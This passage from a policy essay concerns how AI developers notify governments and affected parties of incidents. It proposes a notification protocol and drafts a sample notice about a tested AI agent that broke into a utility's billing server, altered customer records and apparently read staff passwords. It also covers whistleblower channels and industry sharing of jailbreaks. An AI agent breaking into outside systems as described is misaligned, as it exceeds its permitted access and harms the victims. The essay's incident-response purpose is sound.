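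A company can get most of the benefit of a second route, with far fewer contradictions, by sending one message, asking for an acknowledgement, and using the other route only if nobody replies by a deadline. If the routes fail independently, about one message in a hundred still goes missing, but the company sends a second account in roughly ten cases out of a hundred instead of all of them. Waiting for a reply delays the second message, so the company should use both routes at once if the attack is still under way.

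### A minimum notification protocol

A written protocol could be short. The times here are suggestions, and a company and an agency could agree on others:

| Part | A workable rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts at all hours | A name, a deputy and a staffed telephone number on each side | A warning waits in an inbox that staff check once a day |
| Acknowledgement deadline | A person, not an automatic reply, confirms within four hours | The sender wrongly assumes that someone has read the message |
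| Escalation | After four hours of silence, the sender phones the deputy, then the national cyber agency | The matter rests because nobody answered |
| Case number | The same number on every message about the incident | Offices mistake two reports of one break-in for two break-ins |
| Known and unknown facts | Separate lists of what staff have confirmed, what they suspect and what they haven't checked | Staff wait for complete facts, or a recipient mistakes a guess for a finding |
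| Dated updates | Each message gives the time of the next one | An early mistake stands uncorrected |
| List of everyone informed | Each office and the time it heard | Each office assumes that another has passed the news on |
| Publication rule | Two days' warning, and a limit on how long either side can ask for silence | One side surprises the other, or blocks publication for good |
| Authority to commit | The company's contact can promise logs and engineers' time; the recipient's can take a system offline | Hours pass while people look for someone who can agree |
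| Rehearsals | Two unannounced test calls a year, one of them at night | The telephone number turns out to be wrong during an emergency |

For the water utility, the first notice might read:

> Case 27-014, first notice, Saturday 6 March 2027, 15:20 UTC. An AI agent we were testing broke into your billing server on Thursday. You may also have a security flaw to fix. We have confirmed that the agent changed 12 customer records. We suspect that it read a file of staff passwords, so please change them now. We have not yet checked whether it reached other servers. We have stopped the agent and kept its logs. We told your national cyber response team at 14:50. We will write again by 21:00 today, even if we have nothing new, and will give you two days' warning before we publish anything. Please confirm by 19:20 that a person has read this. If we don't hear from you, we will phone your deputy contact.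 Our incident manager can send you the logs and connect you with the engineers.

An engineer could write this in twenty minutes. It opens with the break-in because a reader who sees only "a security flaw" may put off responding.

The Frontier Model Forum objects to reporting deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis, because companies will either send unreliable reports or struggle to comply. That is a fair objection to a short deadline for a final report, but it applies little to a first notice like this one, which doesn't try to explain why the agent broke in. The Forum also points out that an institution may be able to receive reports but not act on them, so the recipient's contact needs the power to take a system offline.

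Listing unknown facts in an incident notice creates a legal risk, because a plaintiff could quote "we haven't checked" in court. Limits on how authorities can use these notices would help, but Piper Alderman notes that the Australian government's November announcement of its planned safety rules doesn't mention any such limits.

The publication rule will probably cause the most argument. The mutual agreement that Services Australia wanted would let an agency hide an embarrassing weakness from the public indefinitely. An affected party should be able to ask for silence until it has fixed the flaw, but for no longer than perhaps 30 days. If attackers are already using the flaw elsewhere, the company may have to warn others sooner.

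Governments can settle some of this themselves. HeadTopics reports that Prime Minister Albanese has said Australia's AI standards, due by the end of 2026, will require a proper way of notifying the government. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that Australia's Home Affairs department has ordered a government-wide stocktake of systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit. Officials could also use the stocktake as a contact list if they recorded who is responsible for each system at night.

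### Could the owner become a gatekeeper?

An owner who must keep track of every message can easily end up having to approve each one. The engineer in the invented case would then have to wait for the owner to return from a weekend trip. Deputies help, but a better safeguard is to let the security team send the first notice without the owner's consent, as long as it opens a case at the same time. The owner can add recipients but can't stop the notice.

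A contact can also make an incident look smaller by rewording the notice, even with good intentions. To limit this, the engineer who read the logs should approve the list of facts, the record should include every draft, and the recipient should have the engineer's phone number. These measures won't stop executives who are determined to hide something, but they would have to overrule a named person in writing.

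The owner's department also matters. Lawyers may want to hold back a notice that could become evidence, and government-affairs staff may postpone one that would annoy a minister whose support they want. Security staff know the logs best, but they may overlook incidents that involve no break-in, as OpenAI's handling of the wiki episode suggests. The EU code describes an executive who monitors risk and has no product responsibilities, and the owner could reasonably report to that person. Lawyers would still advise on every case, but the owner would decide when to send the notice.

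Researchers have reason to worry about any new office that tracks what people tell outsiders. Kai Chen's remark about scaling at maximum speed was an opinion about the industry, and he shouldn't have to log it as a case before making it. The owner's authority should cover notices about particular incidents and promises to outside bodies, but not papers, talks or opinions. If a paper about an open incident might reveal a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, the owner could ask for a delay of a fixed number of days but would have no say over the findings.

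These safeguards leave the owner with less power than a spokesperson has. The owner can still make sure that an outside body gets the prompt and accurate notices it mainly needs, without controlling what everyone else says. Some executives will find this unsatisfactory, because a company that wants one message usually wants to control it too.

### Routes that must bypass the contact

An employee may need to report that the contact has hidden an incident, but she has no usable way to do so if that person is her only route to the government. Channels for staff concerns therefore have to be separate from the incident record, run by different people, and inaccessible to the record's owner.

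OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, meets much of this requirement. Staff may report concerns to outside authorities, including regulators, police forces and Congress, without telling the company first. The policy gives the California attorney general's hotline as an example. OpenAI forbids retaliation against staff who report in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe something is wrong. In July 2024, whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. If that allegation was accurate, the current policy is a large improvement.

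OpenAI staff can raise concerns internally through an anonymous line that the compliance team manages. The company aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. It sets no such targets for AI safety concerns. Compliance staff discuss those with experts and may pass them to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a safety committee of the board, but they may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous will therefore get a firmer timetable if she can describe her worry as a broken rule.

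California's SB 53 adds legal protection for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company and send them monthly updates. Another California law protects employees more generally when they tell a government agency about something they reasonably believe breaks the law.

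These protections are a poor fit for an incident like the Medicare breach. It posed no obvious catastrophic risk, so an OpenAI engineer unhappy about the delay in August might not have qualified under SB 53. She could have called the California attorney general if she thought the break-in was illegal, but he doesn't run the portal. SB 53 doesn't list foreign agencies among the protected recipients, and it is unclear whether Services Australia would count as an outside authority under OpenAI's policy. Calling a private affected party, such as the water utility, would be riskier still because OpenAI bans unauthorised disclosure.

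OpenAI could close this gap by adding affected parties and their national cyber agencies to the policy's list, perhaps for cases where an employee has reported an intrusion internally and nobody has sent a notice within a week. These would be private notices about break-ins, and recipients could check their own servers, which should ease a company's worry that staff might send wrong or half-understood warnings.

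OpenAI's ban also covers leaks to the media. According to the policy's EU appendix, however, law in the EU may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act on a report or when the employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

A government can also undo these protections by accident. Suppose an employee tells the cyber agency about a hidden break-in, and the agency phones the company's contact about it. If only three people had seen the log of the break-in, the company can guess who reported it. Officials who receive a tip should ask the company for records covering a wider period or several systems, so the request doesn't point to one person. Other governments could also open anonymous reporting channels, as the European Commission did for its AI Office in November 2025.

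### What companies share through the Frontier Model Forum

Developers already have one common channel, a voluntary information-sharing agreement that all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In May 2026 the Forum listed Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but not xAI.

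The agreement covers information about flaws that could compromise a frontier model, such as jailbreaks, and threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model. It also covers dangerous capabilities, for example in biological weapons, cyber attacks or autonomous action. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, which includes testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. If a rival shares how users get round its safeguards, a company can use that information to fix its own model but not to build a better product.

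Most of the evidence that members use the agreement comes from the Frontier Model Forum. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum says this has helped members make their models safer, and that it used the agreement to write guidance on prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cyber security. The update doesn't give the number of items shared or how quickly members shared them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found the details of how the agreement was implemented and used unclear. The agreement's full text isn't public, as a commenter complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone enforces it.

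Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* cites people familiar with the matter who said that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. So the channel works for at least one purpose, but one that all three companies have a shared incentive to pursue, since copying costs them money. This is weaker evidence on whether a member would tell its rivals about an embarrassing incident of its own.

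The faulty tests with the contractor Irregular would have been a good occasion for members to warn one another through the Forum. Anthropic, Google and Meta were all members and had incidents connected with Irregular, but they disclosed them on different dates. They may have shared warnings privately through the Forum, but none of them has said so publicly. A badly configured test environment doesn't fit neatly into the agreement's categories, which mostly concern attacks on models and what models can do. The Forum could add categories for incidents in which a member's agent harms an outsider and for faults in shared testing tools.

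For now the Forum is an industry body, so it is a doubtful choice for a neutral clearing house. It shares information among its members and is still exploring how to share with governments. Its members also have a common interest in keeping incident rules light. A public agency or an independent nonprofit would have less reason to be lenient with the companies, though it would need money and staff who understand the models.

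The same problem may affect an AI safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. It would have no government oversight, and the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, has argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, as reported in InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). His company competes with theirs, but the worry is reasonable. If the three companies decided what counts as a reportable incident, they could choose a definition that suits their own systems or one that only companies with large compliance teams can follow.

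Antitrust law is another obstacle. Lawyers have warned that American courts might treat coordination among the big labs as an agreement to restrict output. InfoCom reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US government to consider an exemption for safety work, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks companies don't need one. Telling a rival that a test environment is open to the internet doesn't restrict anyone's output, so it should carry much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down.

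### Small developers and countries without an AI institute

At a start-up with twelve employees, one person may do the work of all five departments. With eight outside bodies, there are then only eight possible links, and adding a hub would raise the number to nine. The start-up has no coordination problem, but it may have nobody on duty at night and may not know whom to call in another country. A ready-made notice form would help, and several small developers could pay a security firm to answer a shared emergency number.

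A clearing house could do more for start-ups, particularly if it accepted notices from anyone. The Forum plans to pilot information sharing with companies outside its membership, but it will begin with other frontier developers, so start-ups may wait a long time for access.

A national cyber response team is a sensible default contact for reporting a break-in by an AI agent, because it can help the victim fix the flaw whether the intruder was a person or a model. Most countries have such a team, while many have no AI safety institute, and FIRST, a worldwide association of response teams, publishes a directory of its members. OpenAI's policy on software flaws already allows the company to notify these teams, and it could require notification when its own agents break into a system.

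The response team may not be able to judge whether the agent is likely to return or what else it might have tried. It could ask an AI institute abroad to read the developer's logs, and a clearing house could keep a list of institutes willing to help. Some governments won't want British or American officials to learn about a weakness in their systems, so the affected country should decide what to pass on. A short notice in the recipient's own language, with a telephone number, is less likely to be ignored than a five-paragraph warning in English, which a night-shift technician who can't read it may delete as spam.

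In some countries, the company should tell the victim of an incident before it tells the government. If its AI agent has broken into an opposition newspaper's server, notifying the national authorities could reveal the newspaper's security weakness to the people most likely to exploit it. The company should call the newspaper first and ask which outside body the newspaper trusts.
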